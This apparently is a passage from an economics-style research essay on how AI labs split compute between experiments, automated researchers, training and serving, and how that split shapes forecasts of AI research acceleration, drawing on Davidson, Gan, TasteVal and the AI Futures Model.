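|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | None | 50% | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 24% | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 9% | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| −1 | 2 | 3% | 1.88 | 2.00 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has reliable values of *n*, *w* and *r* for a leading lab, but they show that double counting causes the largest error when *r* is near zero. At *r* = −1, researchers need so few chips that counting those chips twice raises the result by only 6 percent. Near zero, where labour substitutes much better for compute, the same mistake doubles the result. Forecasters who expect rapid acceleration because AI labour can replace experiments therefore have the most reason to check their totals. The error shrinks again if *r* is well above zero, because the lab should then give nearly all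 its compute to researchers and loses little by giving up experiments.

When *r* is negative, more efficient researchers should get a smaller share of the chips. If *n* rises from 1,000 to 1 million at *r* = −0.2, the best share falls from 24 to 9 percent, and acceleration rises from 6.2 to 18. Conserving compute doesn't lower the ceiling of 32, but the lab needs more efficient researchers to get close to it.

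A lab doesn't have to find the exact optimum. In the same example with *n* = 1,000, giving automated researchers 10 percent of research compute yields an acceleration of 5.6, and giving them 50 percent yields 5.2. At 90 percent, the acceleration drops to 1.5. Dean's shares for late 2027 imply an *a* of about 15 percent, which would yield 5.9.

The choice of *w* matters more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for cognitive labour in research generally, because wages and salaries make up about 70 percent of American research and development spending. With *w* = 0.7 and *r* = −0.2, the ceiling rises from 32 to about 410, the best share for researchers becomes 39 percent, and acceleration becomes 21, or 41 with double counting. AI labs spend far more on computing than most research organisations do, so 0.7 may be too high for them.

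The formula also counts every additional researcher in full, so the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes would reduce the effective *n*. More detailed models haven't settled the split either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the division of compute among all its roles in research to later work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat experiment compute and the inference that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, either of which could become a bottleneck. They list how labs divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns.

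### Estimates of how well labour replaces compute

Most estimates of *r* come from other industries. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI argued that compute would soon stop a software-driven acceleration, citing a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014). That study put σ at 0.7, which corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6.

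Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate of σ from data on four AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) for various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more easily a lab can use compute in place of people, the more this price change should raise its ratio of compute to researchers. The ratio rose steeply, which gave a σ of about 2.6. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

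Whitfill and Wu then replaced one input, the amount of research compute, with the number of experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, because a lab may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, yet labs kept paying for them instead of switching to labour. The estimate of σ fell to roughly zero, which makes labour and these experiments strong complements.

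In the example with *n* = 1,000 and equal weights, under the first estimate the lab would give almost all its research compute to automated researchers and accelerate research about 320-fold. Under the second, research would go no faster than today, however many automated researchers the lab ran. The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they multiplied each lab's training compute by a single ratio from OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant by assumption, which is a serious weakness in the version that implies a bottleneck. They also pieced together many of the wages. They plan randomised trials to measure σ more directly.

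### Davidson's reasons for a high ceiling

Davidson thinks *r* for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, higher than almost all the estimates from other industries. The studies behind those estimates typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a forecast of automated research has to extrapolate over factors of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI labour could become smarter and faster too. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

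Estimates of *r* also depend on how long production has to adjust. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they crowd around the same machines at first, but the owner can eventually reorganise production to use the extra workers. Long-run estimates are therefore closer to zero. Human organisations may take years to adjust, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a lab's research in days or weeks.

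Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. This doesn't help if only experiments near the frontier matter, because the frontier moves up as algorithms improve. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments must have fallen. He argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. But the number of researchers also rose sharply over the decade, which weakens his reply because the increase could have hidden the effect of a growing shortage.

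His other main argument is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, which would rule out values of *r* below about −0.3. He points out that with unlimited expert labour, a lab could optimise every part of its software, design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. The lab would need only one of several routes to work without large amounts of compute. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

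Davidson argues for a high ceiling, but he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

### The slow corporation

The slow-corporation comparison from the previous section is an attempt to settle the question without data. The table gives the resources of its three imaginary companies. The last three rows are calculated from the production function with equal weights, ignoring differences in researcher quality.

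| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Researcher-years | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Progress if *r* is near 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 50 |
| Progress if *r* = −0.2 | 0.03 | 1 | 12 |
| Progress if *r* = −1 | 0.008 | 1 | 2 |

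Even if the slow company would achieve very little, the automated company might not achieve far more than the normal one. At *r* = −1, the slow company makes less than a hundredth of the normal company's progress, and the automated company makes only twice as much as the normal one. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can accept both results.

That position, however, requires today's labs to be close to the point where extra labour stops helping. A commenter on Davidson's post argues that this would be an astonishing coincidence. In the 13 years to 2025, the compute available for AI experiments changed by a factor of about 100 million, while the number of people working on frontier AI changed by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. The commenter imagines a world with today's chips but only one slow-thinking researcher. Applied to that world, the formula would predict that billions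 of superhuman researchers could make progress only about four times as fast as the lone researcher, yet real labs are already far more than four times as fast.

The objection applies to every ceiling based on the assumption that today's labour and compute are balanced. Both *w* and the ceiling should be higher if labs are currently short of labour, and lower if they are already short of experiments.

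Critics of the thought experiment answer that experiments have had to grow along with the models. Developers could hardly have invented reasoning models by experimenting on a model the size of GPT-2, which was too weak to reason. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the number of relevant experiments may have changed little while total compute rose enormously. One reply is that a lab with plenty of AI researchers could aim for smaller models, optimising for training runs of around 1e25 FLOP, for instance, and running many experiments near that size. It would give up about a thousandfold in training compute, equivalent to roughly four years of algorithmic progress, so the strategy works only if research is much faster at the smaller scale.

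Another objection is that people probably overestimate the value of labour when they picture the slow company. The company has 625,000 H100s per researcher but only one week, so it couldn't complete an ordinary large training run. Labs have built their methods around the current ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had few researchers and vast computing power would have automated more of its routine testing and learned to train models in a day, so it would do better than a present-day lab forced into the same position.

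The automated company also has a fixed amount of compute, so whatever it uses to run its researchers is unavailable for their experiments. If each of its 200,000 researchers needed half an H100, they would use half its chips.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids some of these arguments by directly measuring how much experiment compute AI models need to match human experts. Its benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours of compute time within a 120-hour period. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the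 baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the chips, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

In the production function, such a multiplier increases the effective amount of *K*. If a multiplier of 2.3 applied to all of a lab's experiments in the example with *n* = 1,000 and *r* = −0.2, the best acceleration would rise from 6.2 to 11.5, and the ceiling from 32 to 74. Applying it that broadly would be a large extrapolation from tasks that fit on one chip. A multiplier of 2 in TasteVal means getting the same results in half the time on the same hardware. Half the hardware might not give the same results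 in the original time, because running experiments side by side leaves fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model that thinks more needs less experiment compute. They ran an earlier model, Opus 5.0, at three levels of reasoning effort, and then in a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the running experiment finished first. The multiplier rose at each step. The last version used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the model at its ordinary maximum effort, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, along with criteria for stopping it early.

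The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53 percent, or very roughly $140. A multiplier of 1.38 would save about 11 of the 40 H100-hours, worth less than $30 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. For experiments this small, the lab would do better to buy more chip time. If each experiment occupied 100 chips, the same thinking would save about $2,750, assuming it saved the same proportion of chip time. The best split therefore depends on the size of the experiments, and careful thinking is most valuable before large ones.

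A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They repeated 24 of the experiments with different random seeds to measure how much of the error was unavoidable. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing the previous score and that minimum, so prediction isn't yet a general substitute for running experiments. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030.

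The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI timelines, the probability of self-reinforcing acceleration from better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long the models took to reach them, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

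TasteVal also gives models a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the research literature. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, which can lead them to waste later experiments.

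*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar trade-off within an agent's token budget. Its system maintains a tree of research plans and repeatedly chooses between developing another plan and carrying out an existing one. As the budget runs down, the system concentrates on the most promising branches. The paper compares it with AutoResearch, in which an agent makes successive changes to the same program and keeps those that help.

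With 1 million tokens for each of six programming tasks, PrimeScientist made 112 attempts in total and AutoResearch made 158. PrimeScientist spent 38 percent of its tokens on planning, so fewer attempts were to be expected. Yet across three repeated searches on each task, the two systems' average scores were almost identical, at about 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one database task, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 to AutoResearch's 0.52 with 250,000 tokens, but 0.57 to 0.54 with 1 million, so planning helped only when enough budget remained to act on it. Yu and colleagues limited tokens but didn't match GPU-hours, so the lower number of attempts doesn't show how much experiment compute a lab would save.

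In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's research agent of the same name on 30 past machine-learning contests, using one, four or eight GPUs, and ranked its entries against those of the human competitors. After 72 hours, the entries averaged the 64th percentile with one GPU. With eight GPUs, they averaged the 76th when the agents built on each other's results, but only the 65th when every attempt started afresh. Four GPUs with shared results did as well as eight. Each GPU came with its own agent, so adding GPUs increased labour and experiment compute together.

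Switching AIRA2's underlying model changed the quality of its thinking while the number of GPUs stayed at eight. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached the 82nd percentile after 24 hours, whereas with Gemini 3.0 Pro it reached only the 76th after three times as many GPU-hours. In these contests, better thinking improved results more than tripling the experiment compute did. The contests involve much smaller training jobs than a leading lab's, so these results don't establish whether the same holds for experiments near the frontier.

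## How much does the research share change forecasts of acceleration?

A lab can speed up research by dividing its research compute better or by giving research a larger share of its total compute. The effect of a larger share on a forecast depends on how strongly the pace of research responds to compute and how fast the lab's total compute is already growing.

### The research share in Gan's model

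Gan models a takeoff period in which capability rises from an AI system that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. The pace of progress at any moment is

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

Here *K* is the lab's total compute, *x* is the share for capability research, and φ is the productivity of the AI model that helps with the research. The exponent ε is the compute elasticity of research, which Gan sets to one half. A lab therefore needs four times as much research compute to double its pace of research. At the same date and capability, halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 percent of its original value.

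On Gan's reference path, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and it completes the takeoff period in month 18. A formula from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the completion month *T* for any other constant share:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

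The exponent uses 12 because the square root of compute doubles every 12 months when compute doubles every six. The last bracket equals 1.83. Halving the share to 25 percent multiplies that value by √2, giving 2.59. Adding 1 gives 2^(T/12) = 3.59, so *T* is 22.1 months.

The table applies the same formula to other shares and slower compute growth. Each column sets the lab's starting productivity so that the 50 percent path takes 18 months.

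| Research share | Completion month, compute doubles every 6 months | Compute doubles every 12 months | No compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.2 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 80% | 15.5 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| 100% | 14.4 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

Raising the share from 50 to 80 percent gives research 60 percent more compute but saves only two and a half months. Gan considers only policies that hold research at or below 50 percent, so the last two rows extend his formula beyond the cases he studied. The 100 percent row is a mathematical limit, because a lab at that share would lose its customer revenue and its safety research.

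Compute growth makes the share matter less. Because compute doubles every six months, a lab that halves its research share has as much research compute in month 6 as the reference lab had at the start. It could then repeat the reference lab's path six months late, and it would already have made some progress, so halving the share delays completion by at most six months, whatever the elasticity. Gan calculates that three labs under a common rule designed to limit the risk of catastrophe would take 69 months instead of 18. According to the formula, a delay that long would require a research share of about 0.06 percent.

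Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. Gan chose the elasticity and the reference shares himself, and assumed that φ rises tenfold during the takeoff. For compute growth, he cites Anthropic, whose compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but he describes that as a fast case.

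The completion dates in the table depend on the elasticity. With compute doubling every six months, halving the share moves completion to month 20.6 if the elasticity is 0.25 and to month 23.4 if it is 1. Raising the share to 80 percent moves completion to month 16.4 with the lower elasticity and month 14.6 with the higher one. The tenfold rise in φ doesn't affect the dates, because any productivity curve that fits the 18-month path gives the same dates for the other shares.

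A lab has less to gain from shifting compute to research if research already gets a large share. Anthropic gave at least 66 percent of its compute spending to training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If all of that counted as research and 66 percent were the share on the 18-month path, giving research the rest of the compute would bring completion forward only to month 15.8.

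### Growth and reallocation in AI 2027

Gan's equation treats all capability research as one use of compute. The AI 2027 table separates experiments from training runs, data generation and automated researchers, and the share for experiments changes much more than the share for research as a whole. The table below multiplies Dean's shares by his figures for the leading lab's average compute. The progress multipliers, also from his table, are the scenario's estimates of how many times faster AI research goes because AI systems do the work.

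| Period | Lab's compute (H100-equivalents) | Experiments' share | Experiment compute (H100-equivalents) | All research and development | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 4% | 10,000 | 65% | Not given |
| 2025 | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 | 68% | Not given |
| 2026 | 4 million | 6% | 240,000 | 70% | Not given |
| Early 2027 | 7 million | 14% | 980,000 | 77% | 4 |
| Spring 2027 | 9 million | 21% | 1.9 million | 77% | 10 |
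| Summer 2027 | 12 million | 28% | 3.4 million | 78% | 50 |
| Late 2027 | 15 million | 35% | 5.25 million | 83% | 2,000 |

Experiment compute grows 525-fold in the scenario because the lab's total compute grows 60-fold and the share used for experiments grows 8.75-fold. Until 2026, nearly all the increase comes from new chips. Between 2026 and late 2027, total compute grows 3.75-fold while the experiments' share grows 5.8-fold, so reallocation contributes more than new chips just as the scenario's research speeds up most.

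The lab can't repeat that reallocation. Raising the experiment share from 35 percent to 100 percent would multiply experiment compute by only 2.9 and leave no chips to train models or run the automated researchers. At the 3.4-fold annual growth that Dean projects for the leading lab, new chips would provide the same increase in about ten months. The 8.75-fold increase from the reallocation equals about 21 months of growth at that rate.

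Training runs and customers each lose 20 percentage points of compute. Experiments gain 31 of those 40 points, and automated researchers, data generation and monitoring gain the other 9. Since training runs are already part of research and development, the total share for research and development rises only from 65 to 83 percent, a factor of 1.28. With Gan's elasticity of one half, that would speed up research by 13 percent. Applying the same elasticity to experiments alone, whose share grows 8.75-fold, would give a threefold speed-up. A forecaster therefore has to apply the elasticity to the category of compute it describes.

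Dean names no training runs for 18 percentage points of 2024 compute. If that compute went to experiments, their share started at 22 percent, and reallocation multiplied their compute by only 1.6.

The progress multiplier rises 500-fold between early and late 2027, much more than growth in compute can explain. Experiment compute grows 5.4-fold. The number of automated researchers doubles and each one writes nearly twice as fast, so their combined output grows 3.7-fold. Even if research sped up in proportion to both experiment compute and researcher output, the multiplier would rise only 20-fold. The remaining factor of 25 has to come from the AI systems becoming better researchers.

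The forecasters produced these multipliers by estimating how much each generation of AI systems would speed up research, then interpolating between the estimates, so Dean's compute shares didn't determine them. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the earlier model of progress up to full coding automation treated labour as the only input to software research, and the model of later progress assumed no increase in compute. Cutting the experiments' share from 35 to 10 percent would have changed the compute table but not the multiplier of 2,000.

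### The AI Futures Project's revision

The new model, published in December 2025, makes experiment compute a separate input. With the median value for every parameter, it has the superhuman coder arriving in December 2031, while the comparable version of the old model had it arriving in January 2027. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
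|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI systems that automate only part of the research | 2 years |
| New estimates for other parameters, mainly the trend in AI coding ability | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the two-year item corrects a mistake in the old model, which implicitly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. Under that assumption, AI systems that doubled the pace of research would double it forever. A bug in how the model interpolated between current AI systems and the superhuman coder also exaggerated the speed-up from partial automation.

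The new model usually predicts a slower takeoff too, although it still gives a 38 percent probability of one at least as fast as the old model's median. A correction in January 2026 made the forecast dates for the superhuman coder and the end of the takeoff slightly later. The forecasters don't rely on the model alone. One of them, Eli Lifland, put his own median for full coding automation at mid-2032, compared with the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

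### From chips to progress in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model calculates progress in a loop:

- It multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, its main measure of capability. A lab that doubles its efficiency gets the same increase in effective compute as a lab that doubles its training compute.
- More effective compute lets AI systems automate a larger fraction of coding tasks. The model assigns human coders and automation compute to the tasks in the most productive way. Tasks substitute poorly for each other, so the ones that remain slow hold back the rest.
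- It discounts coding labour for the difficulty of working in parallel. By default, 100 times as much labour counts as about ten times as much.
- It combines coding labour with experiment compute to get the rate at which the lab can run experiments. The formula is the same kind of production function as before, with *r* at about −0.155, so the two inputs are mild complements.
- It multiplies the rate of experiments by research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The best human researchers have about 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and AI taste improves as effective compute grows.
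- The result, research effort, raises software efficiency. Each further doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the one before.

Higher efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop begins again. Once AI systems have automated coding, extra coding labour helps less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration then depends mostly on research taste. In the median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

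The model projects the lab's total compute over time, but it treats the shares for training, experiments and automated coders as fixed percentages. If these percentages and the share for everything else add up to 100, the model doesn't count any chip twice.

The developers considered having the lab choose its shares optimally, but they prioritized other work that they expected to affect the results more. They also found it hard to define what the lab should optimize for. If it wanted the best possible model at the end of the year, it should use all its chips for experiments until some date and then switch them all to training, which no real lab would do. One developer suspected that the fixed shares are inefficient, meaning that the lab could progress faster by moving some chips between experiments and automated coders.

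Forecasts with fixed shares don't account for changes in the best split. In the previous section's example, the best share for automated researchers fell from 24 to 9 percent as they became more efficient. But a wide range of shares performed almost equally well there, which supports the developers' decision to leave varying shares for later.

The model raises experiment compute to the power of 0.65 before combining it with labour, so doubling the experiments' share of compute increases the rate of experiments by at most 57 percent, and by less if the lab is short of coding labour. Gan's elasticity of one half would give 41 percent. The effect of labour is much less certain. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201.

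METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that omits some of these parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It multiplies powers of labour and compute together, which is the *r* = 0 case of the production function, so a given percentage increase in research compute has the same effect however much labour the lab has. If AI systems can do a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly, labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, or 100 times at 99 percent automation. AI systems in the model never automate all the work, so people always remain a constraint.

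### What happens when compute growth slows

A larger research share gives the lab a one-time increase in research compute. Once the share stops rising, research compute grows only as fast as the lab's total compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the growth rate of research compute determines the speed of progress.

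The forecasting model measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI systems complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The model counts compute used for training runs and experiments but not for serving, and it has no separate input for running automated researchers.

The time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, with improvements possibly getting harder to find as algorithms advance. After an adjustment period, this gives two relationships between growth rates:

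growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = δ × growth in experiment compute

The constant γ measures how much longer the time horizon becomes as effective compute increases, and δ measures the return to experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, the compute used for each grows at the same rate as the total. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of R&D compute, so it halves if R&D compute grows half as fast.

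Only changes in the research share affect this result, not its size. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research and development compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months. On that evidence, a lab that doubled its research share once would eventually gain about one extra doubling of the time horizon, or seven months of progress at the old rate. This is close to the six-month limit in Gan's model because in both cases the lab gains about as much as it would by waiting for its compute to double.

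Whitfill and colleagues then put OpenAI's projection of its compute spending into the model. The projection follows the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. In the model, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after spending slows.

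To test the relationship between compute and time horizon, the researchers compared models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within a family were trained with essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon grew roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, as the forecasting model requires, but there were signs of shrinking gains at the highest compute levels. Allowing for shrinking gains lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

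These forecasts exclude the possibility that interests many forecasters most, that automated researchers could accelerate algorithmic progress. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, so adding researchers has no effect. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only while compute is the main bottleneck. When they add human researchers as an input, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. But that version still doesn't include automated researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster than those of human researchers.

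A different problem arises if a lab changes how it divides compute within research. Suppose final training runs take 10 percent of research and development compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, and experiments take the rest. Moving half the training compute to experiments would raise experiment compute by only 6 percent. If δ is 0.95, a value Whitfill and colleagues take from a study of OpenAI, effective compute would end up 47 percent lower.

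The same constant implies that the lab could nearly triple its effective compute by dividing research compute equally between training and experiments. Labs are unlikely to miss such a large gain, so either the constant is wrong for big changes or labs use much of the compute outside final runs for something other than improving algorithms, perhaps training large models that they never release. The proportional forecast is therefore most reliable when labs keep roughly the same split within research compute.

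Recent progress also fits the model less well than the older trend does. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the time horizon's recent doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth in a year. One of its forecasters thinks the most likely cause is that labs greatly increased reinforcement learning from 2024 onwards. If so, this is another reallocation of compute that can't continue indefinitely, and the trend should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up most training compute.

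### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

In the models with a feedback loop, better AI systems can add to progress even if compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the AI systems' ability to find them.

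The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, each improvement is smaller than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that a one-point increase would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents arrived, or about 60 percent of what the loop requires.

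A loop below the threshold can still greatly increase the effect of an initial improvement. At a strength of 0.6, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. The same multiplication would apply to the gain from a larger research share. At a strength of 0.8, the total would be 5 percent, so forecasts become very sensitive to the estimated strength as it approaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that AI's contribution has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

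The estimate is rough. The return to research, the first term in the loop, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Published figures for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for pre-training small models to 10-fold a year for the entire development process. The 9 percent is also weakly supported, because it is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

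The way a lab divides its research spending could be used to estimate how much extra compute would increase its research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by adding up the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. If experiments took 60 percent of a lab's research budget, for example, 10 percent more experiment compute would increase research effort by 6 percent. This works for small changes at a lab that spends efficiently, meaning that an extra dollar would add as much research effort if spent on chips as on staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that goes to inference for research, which includes running automated researchers.

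A shortage of compute for experiments can also weaken the loop as it runs, by limiting what better AI systems can contribute. A lab could postpone this bottleneck by giving experiments a larger share of its compute, but only until it had no more chips to shift from other uses.

An acceleration may end for a similar reason if AI systems improve only some of a lab's algorithms. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI research cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The whole process then needs about half as much compute as before, and more work on that step barely reduces the total further. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

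The 15 percent threshold leaves out another feedback loop, in which better models earn more money and that money buys more chips. At a single company, this loop depends partly on the chips that serve customers, so moving those chips to research strengthens the research loop but weakens the revenue loop.

### Two labs, two directions

OpenAI's figures for 2025 show the difference between total and research capacity. The research and development shares of its spending cover whole years, so the table multiplies them by average capacity, taken as the midpoint between Epoch AI's year-end estimates.

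| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total capacity (H100-equivalents) | 245,000 | 1.06 million | 4.4-fold |
| Research and development share of spending | 74% | 50% | 0.68-fold |
| Implied research and development capacity (H100-equivalents) | 181,000 | 532,000 | 2.9-fold |

A forecaster who assumed a constant research share would have expected research capacity to grow 4.4-fold. With an elasticity of one half, the lower share made research about 18 percent slower than that forecast implied. At OpenAI's growth rate, about three months of new chips would make up the missing research capacity.

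This calculation applies shares of dollars to numbers of chips, which is correct only if each H100-equivalent costs the same for research as for serving. A price difference that stayed the same in both years would mostly cancel out of the growth rate. But if research chips had cost the same as serving chips in 2024 and 20 percent more in 2025, research capacity would have grown 2.7-fold instead of 2.9-fold. The range of 69 to 80 percent for the 2024 research share gives growth between 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold.

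The choice of unit makes a larger difference. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew only 1.8-fold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The cost of each H100-equivalent appears to have fallen sharply, so spending growth understates the growth in capacity.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute spending that went to training, research and its own use of Claude rose from about 50 percent in the first half of 2025 to at least 66 percent in the first half of 2026. Total compute spending grew 3.8-fold over the same period, so spending on those uses grew about fivefold. Most of that increase came from growth in the total, and the higher share contributed a factor of 1.3.

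In Gan's equation, a fivefold increase in research compute makes progress 2.2 times as fast, even if the AI models doing the research don't improve. The increase in research's share of compute contributes a factor of 1.15 to that speedup. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so by Gan's equation, more compute could explain the whole acceleration. But Gan designed the equation for a future takeoff, and spending is only a rough measure of computing capacity.

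The model by Whitfill and colleagues leads to a different interpretation, because in it improvements keep getting harder to find and a lab needs steadily growing compute just to maintain its pace. Anthropic's pace would then have doubled only if its research compute had started growing much faster than before or something else had contributed, most obviously the AI systems that now do part of the research. Yearly figures for Anthropic's research compute from before 2025 would help decide between these explanations.

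## How quickly can a lab move compute between uses, and how far can its total grow?

Raising a lab's research share is easier in a forecast than in practice, because the lab has to find chips that suit research and take them away from another use. Anthropic presents this as fairly easy. In the prospectus for its share sale, it calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that any unit can replace any other, and says it directs this pool to research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan, who quotes the phrase, also cites the prospectus's warning that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

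### From one job to another

The simplest change is to move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers. Both jobs are inference, and if both use the same model, the lab only has to send the chips different requests. The lab can also use those chips to generate training data or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, after loading the model it needs.

*7.2 Autoscaling*, part of a handbook by Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, divides the time it takes to start a model into four steps: getting the GPUs, loading the software, loading the weights and starting the program that runs the model. At 10 gigabytes a second, the 5 terabytes of weights in Dean's example would take more than eight minutes to load. That delay is usually acceptable for research but may not be for customers. A lab that can't restart its serving machines quickly therefore has to keep spare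 ones running, which leaves fewer available for other uses.

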